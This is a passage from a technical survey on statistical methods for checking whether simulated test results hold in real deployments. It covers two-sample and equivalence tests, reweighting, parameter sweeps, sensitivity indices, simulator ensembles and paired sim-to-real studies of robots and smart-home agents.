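One such test uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It needs a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two environments are. With a common choice, the score is 1 for identical environments and approaches 0 for very different ones. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give a formula for the squared discrepancy that amounts to

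MMD² = (mean similarity among simulated environments) + (mean similarity among real ones) − 2 × (mean similarity between simulated and real)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three means are equal and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero. Unlike a percentile, the MMD depends on the fleet's spread. For example, the nominal environment might have a fixed delay of 60 milliseconds, while the fleet's delays are normally distributed around 60. With a kernel that scores 0.61 for delays 20 milliseconds apart, the MMD is 0.40 if the fleet's standard deviation is 20 milliseconds and 0.05 if it is 5.

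Even samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance. To allow for this, *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes a permutation test. The analyst pools the data, shuffles the labels many times and recomputes the MMD each time. If the observed MMD is above 95% of the shuffled values, the analyst concludes that the distributions differ.

An MMD of 0.40 means little to most engineers. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, favour a test with a result that is easier to interpret, the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. In the delivery example, suppose the company has measured the environments of 200 randomly chosen vehicles and generated 200 simulated environments. It trains the classifier on half of each set and keeps the other 200 environments, 100 real and 100 simulated, for testing.

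If the sets are indistinguishable, the classifier can only guess, and its expected accuracy is 50%. The standard error is √(1/(4 × 200)), or 3.5 percentage points. An accuracy of 60% is therefore about 2.8 standard errors above chance (0.10/0.035). Guessing would reach 60% or more about three times in 1,000, so the company can conclude that its simulated environments differ from the fleet's.

The calculation assumes independent items. If the 100 real records in the test set came from ten vehicles driven for ten days each, they would contain much less information than records from 100 vehicles.

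The classifier can also help the company find how the simulated environment differs from the real ones. The company can start with the factors that most influence the classifier's predictions. The vehicles that the classifier most confidently labels as real have the environments that the simulator reproduces worst.

However, a high accuracy can have a trivial cause. *SimEval-IR* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating simulated users of search engines, warns that a classifier may pick up timestamp conventions or missing fields instead of behaviour. It requires two further classifiers, one trained only on such metadata and one trained on shuffled labels. The main result is meaningful only if both score near chance.

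Simulated users of software agents are often easy to tell from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators, with 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated items for each. A simple linear classifier separated real from simulated with an accuracy between 90.92% and 99.63%. These figures leave open how much an agent's success rate would change, since the classifier may rely on habits of speech that don't affect the agent. (A later section describes a similar test of simulated tool responses.)

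### Showing that two sets match

A test may find no difference because it had too little data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for a test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, a test at the 5% level has a power of 89% with 200 items but only 22% with 20. A company that measured few vehicles would therefore usually pass even if the difference were real. Liu and Gandy note that no simulator is exactly right, so with enough data a test of exact equality will reject every one.

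Unlike an ordinary test, an *equivalence test* assumes that the two sets differ by at least some margin, and the analyst concludes that they match only if the data contradict this. Suppose the warehouse company accepts a difference of up to 10 milliseconds between the nominal delay and the fleet's mean. It measures 40 robots and finds a mean of 63 and a standard deviation of 20. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is equivalent to checking whether a 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin. The interval for the difference runs from −2.3 to 8.3 milliseconds, so the company can claim equivalence. With the same mean and standard deviation from only ten robots, the interval would run from −8.6 to 14.6. An ordinary test would then find no significant difference, but the equivalence test would not establish a match.

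Even with 40 robots, the company has shown only that the means are close. The margin has to apply to something that determines the result, and it has to be small enough for the claim. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) relates the accuracy of the best possible classifier to the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. The distance equals twice the accuracy, minus one. If the best classifier can tell the two sets of environments apart with 60% accuracy, the distance is 0.2, and the average failure rates over the two sets can differ by at most 20 percentage points.

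That is useless for a claim about a failure rate of 0.3%. To show that the difference is under 0.3 points this way, the company would have to show that the best possible accuracy is below 50.15%. Even if the sets were identical, it would need about 300,000 test items for an even chance of showing this. It would also have to know that no classifier could do better than the one it used. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) likewise notes that an accuracy other than 50% in such a test reveals a mismatch, but that passing does not guarantee validity.

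The MMD has a related weakness. It bounds the difference in averages only for functions that are smooth in a sense set by the kernel. With the usual kernels, a failure rate that jumps from 0 to 1 at 100 milliseconds is not smooth in that sense.

Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the smallest margin at which the test would have a given power, such as 80%, if the two distributions were identical. This keeps the test workable, but it ties the margin to the amount of data, so a company with fewer measurements gets a wider margin. Starting from the largest difference at which the safety claim would still hold is better. Liu and Gandy also found that a version of the test based on a normal approximation leads to a finding of equivalence too often when the margin is small. Their resampling version controls this error better but more often fails to confirm a real match.

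### Deriving the margin from a safety requirement

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, obtain the margin from a proof of safety. They study systems that estimate their state, such as position, from camera images and pass the estimate to a known controller. In the original environment, they divide the possible states into small tiles, collect many estimates in each tile and calculate confidence intervals for how often each error occurs. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour among all systems whose error rates lie within those intervals.

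For a new environment, the method records true and estimated states and calculates the probability that the new error rates also lie within the intervals. If they do, the safety guarantee applies there too. The intervals act as an equivalence margin, and the model checker has already calculated how a difference of that size could affect safety. The recordings must include the true state, which ordinary telemetry does not provide.

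In the main experiment, a simulated agent must reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The researchers collected 200 estimates in each of 576 tiles. Verification guaranteed at least a 69% probability of success from the starting corner, which is cautious, since the agent succeeded in every run in the unchanged environment. They then computed the confidence that the guarantee applied in fourteen test environments, with 1,000 runs in each.

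| Test environments | Success rate | Confidence that the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Four with unchanged noise | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Ten with a constant bias added to the estimates | 2.5% to 50.5% | 0.0000 |

The separation is perfect, but the changes were large. Peper and colleagues left out environments with smaller biases because they could not say conclusively whether these lay outside the model. In the mildest of the ten they kept, the agent failed about half the time, which a company would probably notice without a statistical test. Their theorem applies to the lowest confidence among the tiles, but the table shows the median, so the guarantee could be invalid in almost half the tiles while the score stayed above zero. The guarantee is also sensitive to tile size. In a small side experiment, halving the tile width raised the verified success probability from 3.6% to 99.98%.

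Both test systems are simulations, and the method checks one new environment at a time. A company would have to repeat the check on a random sample of deployments to estimate what share of its fleet the guarantee covers.

### Reweighting simulated results

Once a company knows how common each type of environment is in its fleet, it can correct results from a simulator that generated them in the wrong proportions. *Importance weighting* does this by giving each run a weight equal to its environment type's share in the fleet divided by that type's share in the simulator.

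Suppose the simulator draws delays evenly between 20 and 120 milliseconds, and runs with delays above 100 milliseconds fail. The raw failure rate is then 20%, but only 2.3% of robots in the fleet have such delays. Each failing run therefore gets a weight of 0.023/0.2, or about 0.11, and every other run gets 0.977/0.8, or about 1.22. The weighted failure rate is 2.3%, which matches the fleet's. This calculation applies Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula run by run, and it depends on the same assumption that robots with the same delay fail equally often.

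Unequal weights reduce the amount of information the runs provide. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a method for evaluating language-model systems, measures this loss with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each run. In the example, 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 836 equally weighted ones.

A high effective sample size does not guarantee a good estimate. If the simulator produced a delay above 100 milliseconds in one run per 1,000 on average, there would be a 37% chance that a batch of 1,000 runs contained none. All the weights would then be equal, the effective sample size would be 1,000, and the estimated failure rate would be zero. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) reports a subtler case from simulated medical trials. As the trial and target populations overlapped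 less, the effective sample size of its own weights fell from 828 to 134, while that of a conventional method fell only from 899 to 644. Despite its higher effective sample size, the conventional method had an error 25% to 47% larger because it had corrected too little.

Weighting works well when the simulated and target sets overlap enough. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) tests a method that chooses weights to make the two sets as similar as possible and caps each weight so that no single item dominates. In one setting, this reduced the average error from 0.163 to 0.046. Some bias remained where the correct weights were larger than the cap.

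Reweighting corrects only the mix of environments, so it can fix a representativeness error but not a fidelity error. Tigre and Souto describe a simulated consumer panel that contains too many young city dwellers and also exaggerates how much they want to buy. New weights would fix the mix of people but not the exaggeration. Correcting an average can also increase the bias for some subgroups. Tigre and Souto cite a study by Krsteski and colleagues in which a correction for the whole population reduced the bias for non-Hispanic white respondents by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%.

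Reweighting the original 1,000 runs at 60 milliseconds cannot help. They all passed, so any weighted average of them is still a 100% pass rate. None of the runs had a delay of 100 milliseconds, so the weight for a robot with that delay would be the fleet's share divided by zero, which is undefined.

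## Varying the simulator across the fleet's range

The warehouse company lacks runs at other delays, but it can easily produce them in the simulator. It can repeat its validation at delays from across the range it measured in the fleet and see whether the verdict changes.

### A delay sweep for the 200 robots

In a *one-factor sweep*, the tester changes one setting in steps and keeps the others at their nominal values. Suppose the company divides its 1,000 runs among ten delays from 30 to 120 milliseconds, with 100 runs at each. The table shows the expected number of failures at six of those delays, for a program with a sharp limit at 100 milliseconds and for the S-shaped curve described earlier.

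| Delay (ms) | Failures in 100 runs, sharp limit | Expected failures in 100 runs, S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 90 | 0 | 12 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 110 | 100 | 88 |

With the sharp limit, the change comes somewhere between 100 and 110 milliseconds, so repeating the test at 60 milliseconds could not have found it. A test at 105 halves the range to be searched, and four halvings locate the limit to within a millisecond.

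The company can reject its claim without knowing the exact limit. If the fleet's delays follow the same normal distribution as before, about 0.6% of robots have a delay above 110 milliseconds. If longer delays are never safer, those robots all fail on every run. The fleet's average failure rate is then at least about 0.6%, twice the 0.3% that the company wanted to claim.

Spreading the runs across settings weakens the bound at each one. With 100 runs and no failures at a setting, the upper bound on the failure rate there is about 3%, and the company would need about 10,000 runs to show a rate under 0.3% at each of ten delays. It can reduce that number by recording how close each run came to failing. Suppose a robot has 8 of its 20 centimetres of clearance left at a delay of 60 milliseconds, and 4 left at 80 milliseconds. If the clearance keeps shrinking at the same rate, it reaches zero at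 100 milliseconds, so the company could estimate the limit from two settings with no failures.

A changed verdict refutes the representativeness assumption within the simulator's model of the warehouse. If the fleet contains robots with delays of 110 milliseconds, the clean record at 60 doesn't apply to them. The failures could still come from an error in the simulator, which few people will have checked at 110. An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence because it covers only the factors and ranges the company tested. With the sharp limit, a sweep from 40 to 80 milliseconds would have found no failures. Since a sample of 40 robots can easily miss the slowest ones, the sweep should go well past the longest delay in the sample. If the simulator doesn't model radio interference from the building next door, no choice of settings will show its effects.

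### Which factors change the result

Many tests of robot policies change one factor at a time, often using altered versions of the LIBERO tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), for example, varies the camera, the robot's starting position, the wording of instructions, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the scene layout.

A policy's measured robustness can depend heavily on which factor testers vary. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that the policy π0.5 succeeded in about 96% of attempts on LIBERO-PRO when testers restyled the objects or reworded the instructions, but in only 20.8% when they swapped the objects' positions. Tests that varied only appearance and wording would have made this policy look robust.

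High scores in the standard configuration also hide differences between policies. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), two policies with clean success rates of 95% and 94% fell to about 50% and 58% under perturbation, which reversed their order. With delayed actions, the condition there closest to the warehouse problem, policies kept about 48% of their clean success on average. Of the six models compared in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the one with the best clean average dropped to 73.9% under perturbation, while a model that had ranked below several others came first with 85.3%.

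Averages can hide changes as well. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) paired 80 household episodes with altered copies at three levels of severity. Of the 59 episodes that succeeded in clean conditions, 22 failed at the lowest level of image blur, 44 at the middle level and all 59 at the highest. The strongest lighting change turned 10 successes into failures and 8 failures into successes, so the number of successes fell by only two although 18 outcomes changed. Some of those 18 changes may be due to chance, but a developer making a claim about every deployment needs to look at them.

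To get a fleet's failure rate from these benchmarks, a developer would have to weight the results by how common each condition is in the fleet.

### Failures that need two conditions

Varying one factor at a time can't detect a failure that needs two unusual conditions at once. Suppose that 10% of robots have a slow network, that 10% independently carry heavy loads, and that a robot fails on every run if it has both conditions but never otherwise. About 1% of robots, or two in 200, will then fail. Increasing the network delay alone produces no failures in the simulator, and neither does increasing the load alone. *Colosseum V2* (2026), which tests robot policies with 19 kinds of perturbation, describes combinations as the most challenging conditions a model may face.

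*Sobol indices* can detect such combinations. The tester varies all the factors together and works out how much of the variance in the result comes from each. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026), a study of wireless links between vehicles and roadside equipment, uses the two standard forms. For a factor Xᵢ and a result Y, they are

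first-order index = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total-effect index = E(Var[Y | all factors except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that a factor explains alone, and the total-effect index also includes its interactions with other factors. In the warehouse example, the variance of the result is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A slow network raises a robot's chance of failure from 0 to 10%, so the network alone explains a variance of 0.1² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009, and its first-order index is 0.09. But among robots with heavy loads, the network alone determines whether a robot fails, so its total-effect index is (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9)/0.0099 = 0.91. The large gap between the two indices means that the company must test networks and loads together.

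The usual method needs N(d + 2) simulations for d factors, where N is a base sample size the tester chooses. *CableTract* (2026), a design study for a farm robot, used a variant that needs more simulations. With 20 factors and a base sample of 256, it took 10,752. If 1% of robots fail, a base sample of 256 will contain only two or three failures, far too few for a reliable index. The remaining clearance in centimetres would be a better result to analyse than pass or fail.

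Sobol indices also require the factors to be mutually independent, according to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), but factors in a fleet are often correlated. In the fleet described earlier, delay and load had a correlation of 0.8. Each index is a share of the result's variance, so a factor can have an index of 0.9 even when the result hardly varies. The indices also don't show whether increasing a factor raises or lowers the result. In *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations* (2026), wheel radius explained about 77% of the variance alone and 87% with interactions, but only separate plots showed that performance peaked at an intermediate radius.

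Some engineers use a local analysis, which takes less computation and measures how the result responds to small changes around the nominal point. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses one to choose a threshold for a speed limit and recommends global methods for a broader view. A local analysis at 60 milliseconds would miss the warehouse program's sharp limit, as the second-order correction did.

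### More settings or more repetitions

A company with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more configurations and running each one more times. Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this choice in *ROBOVAST*. Their framework takes a list of factors and their ranges, generates the combinations and runs them in parallel. They tested the navigation software of a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot 4, in 5,480 configurations with 20 runs each. The runs covered five indoor maps and more than 1,800 simulated hours, and took about seven hours on a computing cluster.

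The safety tests put obstacles on or near the robot's path, some of which appeared one or two metres in front of it. A run failed if the robot came closer to an obstacle than a set minimum distance. The failure rate was 39%, and 94% of the failing runs belonged to configurations in which all 20 runs failed. A single run of each of those configurations would have exposed the problem. This pattern is close to the sharp limit in the warehouse example, and it suggests that such limits are more than an assumption that simplifies the arithmetic.

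The results were different when Pasch and colleagues degraded the sensors by adding noise and dropping messages. Only 33% of the failures then came from configurations that always failed, so repeated runs were necessary. They note that 20 runs still leave an uncertainty of up to 22 percentage points either way on a configuration's success rate.

Their failure rates don't describe any fleet, since they chose the obstacles to provoke failures. They also excluded runs in which the software failed to start. The safety results cover 25,966 runs, whereas 1,872 configurations with 20 runs each would give 37,440. A robot that doesn't start can't collide with anything, but a company would want to know whether particular settings caused the missing runs.

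### Searching for the worst case

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, since ten factors with ten settings each give ten billion combinations. In *search-based testing*, a program uses the results so far to choose what to test next. It scores each run by how close the system came to failure, keeps the worst cases, alters or recombines them, and runs the new versions. For the warehouse, the score would be the remaining clearance.

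A search for conditions that cause failures can find a rare failure in few simulator runs, but it can't show how often failures occur, because it deliberately picks bad conditions. One confirmed failure refutes a claim about every deployment if some robot in the fleet actually operates under those conditions. If the search finds nothing, it may still have missed a failure.

Another problem with search is that it finds the simulator's own faults. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) show one road on which the same lane-keeping system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in two others. Their method, MultiSim, runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search and favours roads on which both give similar results.

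The MultiSim study tested three lane-keeping systems with three simulators. A run failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres from the centre of its lane. The researchers then repeated a selection of the failures five times in each simulator that the search had not used. They counted a failure as valid only if it happened every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator and 65% for an older method that searches in two simulators separately and merges the results. Part of MultiSim's advantage over the single-simulator searches comes from a stricter check on the latter, whose failures had to recur in ten repeats across two simulators instead of five repeats in one.

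The best pair of simulators depended on the system under test. One pair reached 98% to 99% validity for two of the systems but only about 26% for the third. MultiSim's main benefit was fewer false alarms. Single-simulator searches generally found more failures in total, and for one system the best of them found about as many valid failures as MultiSim.

Discarding the disputed cases is risky for a safety claim, because a failure that appears in only one simulator could be the realistic one. No real car was involved, so "valid" here means that three simulators agree. A later section describes a second simulator that shared the first one's errors. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the predicted disagreements lay mostly between the roads that passed and the roads that failed. In the warehouse, the equivalent would be a limit of 95 milliseconds in one simulator and 105 in another. The company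 should then plan for 95 until it has measured a real robot.

### Two bounds on what the test left out

No test covers every environment, so a developer may want a mathematical limit on how far the fleet's average can differ from the tested result. Two such bounds exist, but each fails in a common situation.

One bound uses the total variation distance, which caps the difference between two average failure rates. A delay of exactly 60 milliseconds has probability 1 in the nominal test but 0 in a fleet whose delays vary continuously, so the distance is 1. The bound then allows the two failure rates to differ by up to 100 percentage points, as any two failure rates can. Rounding delays to the nearest millisecond barely helps, because about 2% of the fleet is then at 60 milliseconds and the distance is 0.98.

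The bound becomes informative once the test covers a range of delays. If the simulator draws delays evenly between 20 and 120 milliseconds, the distance from the fleet's distribution is about 0.31. Drawing them from the fleet's distribution reduces the distance to zero.

The other bound uses the sensitivity of the failure rate. Suppose the rate never changes by more than L per millisecond of delay. A robot with delay d then has a failure rate within L × |d − 60| of the nominal rate, and averaging over the fleet gives

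|fleet mean − nominal rate| ≤ L × (mean distance from nominal)

For normally distributed delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the mean distance from 60 milliseconds is 20 × √(2/π), or about 16 milliseconds. If L is 0.002 per millisecond, the fleet's mean failure rate is within 0.002 × 16 = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points, of the nominal rate. To keep the difference under 0.3 percentage points, L would have to be below about 0.0002 per millisecond.

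A sharp threshold has no finite L, because the failure rate jumps from 0 to 1 at a single delay. The S-shaped curve has a finite L, but its failure rate rises by 5 percentage points per millisecond at the steepest point. This gives a bound of 80 points, although the true difference is about 3.4 points.

Estimating L near the nominal point can give a bound that is far too low. Between 55 and 65 milliseconds, the S-shaped curve rises by only 0.08 percentage points. A company that estimated L from that interval would calculate a bound of about 0.13 percentage points, but the true difference is more than twenty times that. L has to hold over the fleet's whole range, and the company can't know that it does without testing that range.

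A sweep makes the sensitivity bound much tighter, because the bound now depends on each robot's distance from the nearest tested setting. With steps of 10 milliseconds, no robot within the range is more than 5 milliseconds from a tested setting. An L of 0.002 then allows a difference of at most 1 percentage point for any of these robots, apart from random error in the test results.

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) use the same reasoning to compare a simple mathematical model of a robot with a detailed simulator. They choose sample states so that every possible state is within distance ε of a sample. From each sample, they run the simulator 1,000 times for each command and compare the average outcome with the model's prediction. They fit a function to the measured gaps, then add L × ε to cover the states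 between samples and an allowance for random error. The result is a limit on the average gap that depends on the robot's state and command, so a large gap in one region doesn't raise the limit everywhere.

Sangeerth and colleagues then designed a controller for a TurtleBot that tolerates gaps of that size. In 1,000 simulated runs, it had no collisions, while a controller from an earlier method that ignored the simulator's randomness collided in 44. But all 1,000 runs began from the same position, and the formal guarantee, at about 96% confidence, covers the average path rather than each run. They also estimated L from data, so they could have missed a jump between two samples. The method doesn't extend beyond the simulator, and they leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work.

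### Randomised conditions in testing and in training

The company can test a claim about the fleet's average more directly than with a sweep by drawing the delay for each run at random from the distribution it measured in the fleet. The program with the sharp limit would then have a 2.3% chance of failing each run, so 1,000 runs would produce about 23 failures, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a billion. If all 1,000 runs passed, the 0.3% bound would apply to the fleet's average, provided the simulator is accurate and the fleet measurements are correct.

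Engineers call this kind of random variation *domain randomisation*, but they mostly use the term for a training method. The developer varies conditions widely so that the program learns to cope with them, and the distribution doesn't have to resemble any fleet's. It does have to match the fleet's in testing, when the program is fixed. A company that trained its program on delays from 20 to 120 milliseconds but validated it only at 60 would have no validation results for the other delays.

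Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use randomisation both ways in *AgentRobustBench* (earlier titled *When Simulation Lies*), a study of language-model agents that call software tools. Their test alters 199 clean tasks in 22 ways, each based on a reported software problem or a published study. They ran it on 21 models and grouped the results by which part of the agent's environment had changed.

| What changes | Example | Average drop in accuracy |
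|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | A typing error in the request | Under 5 points |
| The tools on offer | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Information for choosing a tool | A misleading name or description | About 40 points |
| What happens after a call | The first call times out | About 30 points |

Larger models were not reliably more robust. One 32-billion-parameter model lost 40 points when the first call returned an error, while the 8-billion-parameter version of the same model lost 30. The largest open models tested had 32 billion parameters and the only closed model was OpenAI's o4-mini, so the figures may not hold for the stronger models now in use.

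Zhou and colleagues show that each problem occurs in real software, but not how often. In their test, the first tool call always fails, and o4-mini loses about 28 points. Scaled in proportion, the loss would be about half a point for a customer whose tools fail on 2% of first calls and 14 points for one whose tools fail on half of them. The company could learn which customers it has only from deployment logs.

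They also trained a small model on altered tasks, and the results show why training and testing conditions should differ. On tasks with misleading tool information, the original model scored 18.8%. It scored 23.0% after training on other kinds of alteration, and 30.3% after training that included misleading tool information. A developer who tests only on the alterations used in training would see the larger gain, but the smaller gain better indicates how the model would handle problems that nobody thought to include.

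## Running the same tests in simulation and in real deployments

Varying the simulator shows how a program behaves across simulated conditions, but a real robot under the same conditions may behave differently. A company can measure that difference with *paired evaluation*, which means setting up a simulation to match a real deployment and running the same test in both. In the warehouse, one pair might be a real robot's trip through its own aisles with one order and a simulated trip with the same delay, load, floor, starting position and order.

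Suppose the company collects 200 pairs, with these results.

| | Real run passes | Real run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated run passes | 180 | 12 |
| Simulated run fails | 3 | 5 |

*Agreement* is the share of pairs in which both runs have the same result, here 185/200, or 92.5%. A *false clearance* is a test that passes in simulation and fails in the real deployment. The *false clearance risk* is the share of simulated passes that are false clearances, here 12/192, or about 6%.

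Agreement is high here mostly because failures are rare. A simulator in which every run passed would detect no failures, yet it would agree with reality in 183 of the 200 pairs, or 91.5%. The company's simulator missed 12 of the 17 real failures, which the agreement figure doesn't show. The false clearance risk is therefore more useful for a safety claim.

### Correlation across policies

Many robotics researchers run several policies in simulation and in reality, and calculate how well the two sets of scores correlate.

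An early example is *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), in which Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested nine indoor navigation models in a real laboratory room and in a 3D scan of that room loaded into the Habitat simulator. Each model ran five routes through three obstacle layouts, with three repeats, which took 405 real runs and about 40 hours of robot time. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely.

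Part of the cause was that a simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, and the models had learned to use this as a shortcut. The real robot stopped on contact. When Kadian and colleagues turned off sliding, the correlation rose to 0.844. They chose this setting after trying 22 combinations of sliding and simulated motor noise with the same nine models in the same room, so the correlation would probably be lower for a new model or a different building.

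Later work moved from navigation to robot arms. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a set of simulated environments called SIMPLER. They want a policy that outperforms another in simulation to do so in reality too, so that researchers can choose between designs. They say they do not aim to reproduce real behaviour one for one.

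They point out two weaknesses in the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. It gives a lower score to a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if the scores don't fall on a straight line, and it can vary widely because of small, noisy differences when the policies are about equally good. *Rank correlation*, which compares only the order of the policies, avoids the first problem, but it counts a swap between two nearly equal policies as much as a swap between a good one and a bad one.

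Li, Hsu and colleagues therefore proposed the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, the tester finds the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest gap in real success between it and any of them. The score is the average of these gaps over all policies. A score of 0 means the simulator made no ranking errors.

A simulator can score perfectly on all three measures even when its results for every policy are badly wrong. Suppose the warehouse company tests four control programs.

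| Control program | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9% | 97% |
| B | 99.7% | 91% |
| C | 99.5% | 85% |
| D | 99.3% | 79% |

The ranking is right and the points fall on a straight line, so both correlations are 1 and the rank violation is 0. But program A fails 3% of the time in reality and 0.1% of the time in simulation, a thirtyfold difference. Correlation can't reveal this kind of error, because it stays the same when all the simulated scores rise by the same amount or move the same fraction of the way to 100%. To make a claim about the fleet's failure rate, the company needs the differences between the two columns.

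Policies can also rank in the same order in different environments even when their success rates differ. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, the researchers started with a simulated task in which the robot puts a banana in a box. They replaced the banana with corn, a carrot and three other objects, and trained the policies briefly on each. The success rates changed, but the order of the policies did not. A fleet whose robots handle different objects could therefore have very different failure rates at different sites, even if the policies ranked in the same order at every site.

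Some recent studies report high correlations between simulated and real results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98 between its simulated picking tasks and 752 real ones, although the real results came from a separate testing programme. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation in success rates was 0.96 for general manipulation tasks but 0.74 across all tasks. On one task, putting a spoon in a bowl, the policy succeeded 100% of the time in reality and 80% in simulation, and it succeeded in different ways in the two settings. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a larger gap for one policy, which did very poorly at putting an eggplant in a sink in the SIMPLER simulation but had a high success rate on the real robot.

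### A real home where 240 simulated passes did not all hold

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) directly measured false clearances for AI agents that control smart homes. They gave the same light commands in SimuHome, a public simulator, and in a real home with commercial smart lights. They checked the result of each command in several ways after a set delay, which was only 0.05 seconds in some trials. One check used a camera, and they first tested whether it could distinguish between the light being on and off. If it couldn't, they recorded an abstention so that missing evidence would not count as agreement.

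All 240 light trials passed in SimuHome. In the real home, the number of false clearances depended on the check.

| Check in the real home | False clearances in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| Reported completion of the command | 240 |
| The light's state as reported by the home's software | 20 |
| The light as seen by the camera | 42 |
| The light's state once everything had settled | 0 |

The camera failures all occurred on commands to switch a light off, at delays of up to 0.25 seconds. The reported state was wrong only at the shortest delay, 0.05 seconds. The completion check failed every time. In a later test with a live agent, the immediate return read the state from before the update, which may explain those failures.

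Zhan and colleagues chose lights partly because a light that stays on for an extra quarter of a second is harmless. They worry about devices such as a space heater on a smart plug, where an agent may have only the reported state to rely on. Reports can also be wrong for much longer. When a television was switched on externally, the home's software kept reporting its old state for at least about 160 seconds in the two cases they could time well.

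The camera's false clearance risk of 42/240, or 17.5%, depends on the delays the testers chose. A test with more short delays would have produced more failures, so the figure is not a failure rate for smart homes. Zhan and colleagues state that each figure applies only to the exact conditions that produced it, and that changing any of them requires a new measurement.

They also repeated part of the test with different equipment at two other sites, an office (120 trials) and a second home (80 trials). Neither site had any false clearances in completion, reported state or settled state. But the cameras there couldn't time events shorter than a second, so they gave no verdict at short delays. The other two sites therefore provide no comparable result for the check that failed 42 times in the first home.

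Zhan and colleagues trace the clean results to how the lamps report their state. At both sites, the software changed the reported state only after the device confirmed the command, so an agent could not read a wrong state. The second home also had devices that reported success 50 to 500 milliseconds before they acted. To support a claim about a fleet, a company should therefore check how the devices in each home report their state. The reported-state result from any one of these sites would have misled a company about a home whose devices report differently.

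### Predicting which passes will fail

Real trials are expensive, so Zhan and colleagues tested whether the results of some trials could predict false clearances in others. They used 586 calibration trials to estimate a failure risk for each combination of check, command and type of test. If k of a combination's n passes were false clearances, the estimate was (k + ½)/(n + 1), which avoids risks of exactly 0 or 1 when there are few trials.

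They then held these estimates constant and applied them to a new type of test in the same home, in which a door sensor triggers a lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's real software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The first round had 36 trials in three sessions under natural light. The second had 96 trials in eight sessions on one day, with curtains to control the light.

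The table gives the *Brier scores* for the camera check. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, so lower is better.

| Basis of the forecast | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier pass, treated as a 1% risk | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Average risk for the type of test and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
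| Timing records for each device and command ("strong lookup") | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| SimVerity's risk estimates | 0.111 | 0.088 |

SimVerity's estimates scored better than the average-risk forecast in all eleven sessions, but that forecast is a weak baseline. Predicting each round's overall failure rate for every trial would have scored 0.157 in the first round and 0.219 in the second, which is slightly better than the average-risk forecast in the first round and slightly worse in the second. Six of the eight second-round sessions also produced identical results, trial by trial, so the eight sessions provide less evidence than eight independent tests would.

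SimVerity scored better than the strong lookup in the first round, but the difference could be due to chance. In the second round, the lookup won seven of the eight sessions. Zhan and colleagues hypothesise that memorised timings work best when conditions stay the same, and that their broader categories may cope better with change. All the prediction evidence comes from one home and one new type of test, with 132 trials in total, so it can't show whether risks learned in one home apply in another.

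A live agent chooses its own actions, so it may do one thing in simulation and another in the real home, which leaves no matching pair of runs to compare. Two custom agents running on a small local model followed the planned scenarios in 52% to 88% of simulated runs. Hermes, an existing agent framework, followed them in every run with the same model, and one of the custom agents reached 100% after Zhan and colleagues switched it to Grok 4.5. They also tested a planning agent in the real home. Of the 32 runs it passed in simulation, 12 failed in the home when judged by camera, 4 when judged by reported state, and none when judged after settling. The results with fixed commands were similar.

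### A second simulator with the same blind spots

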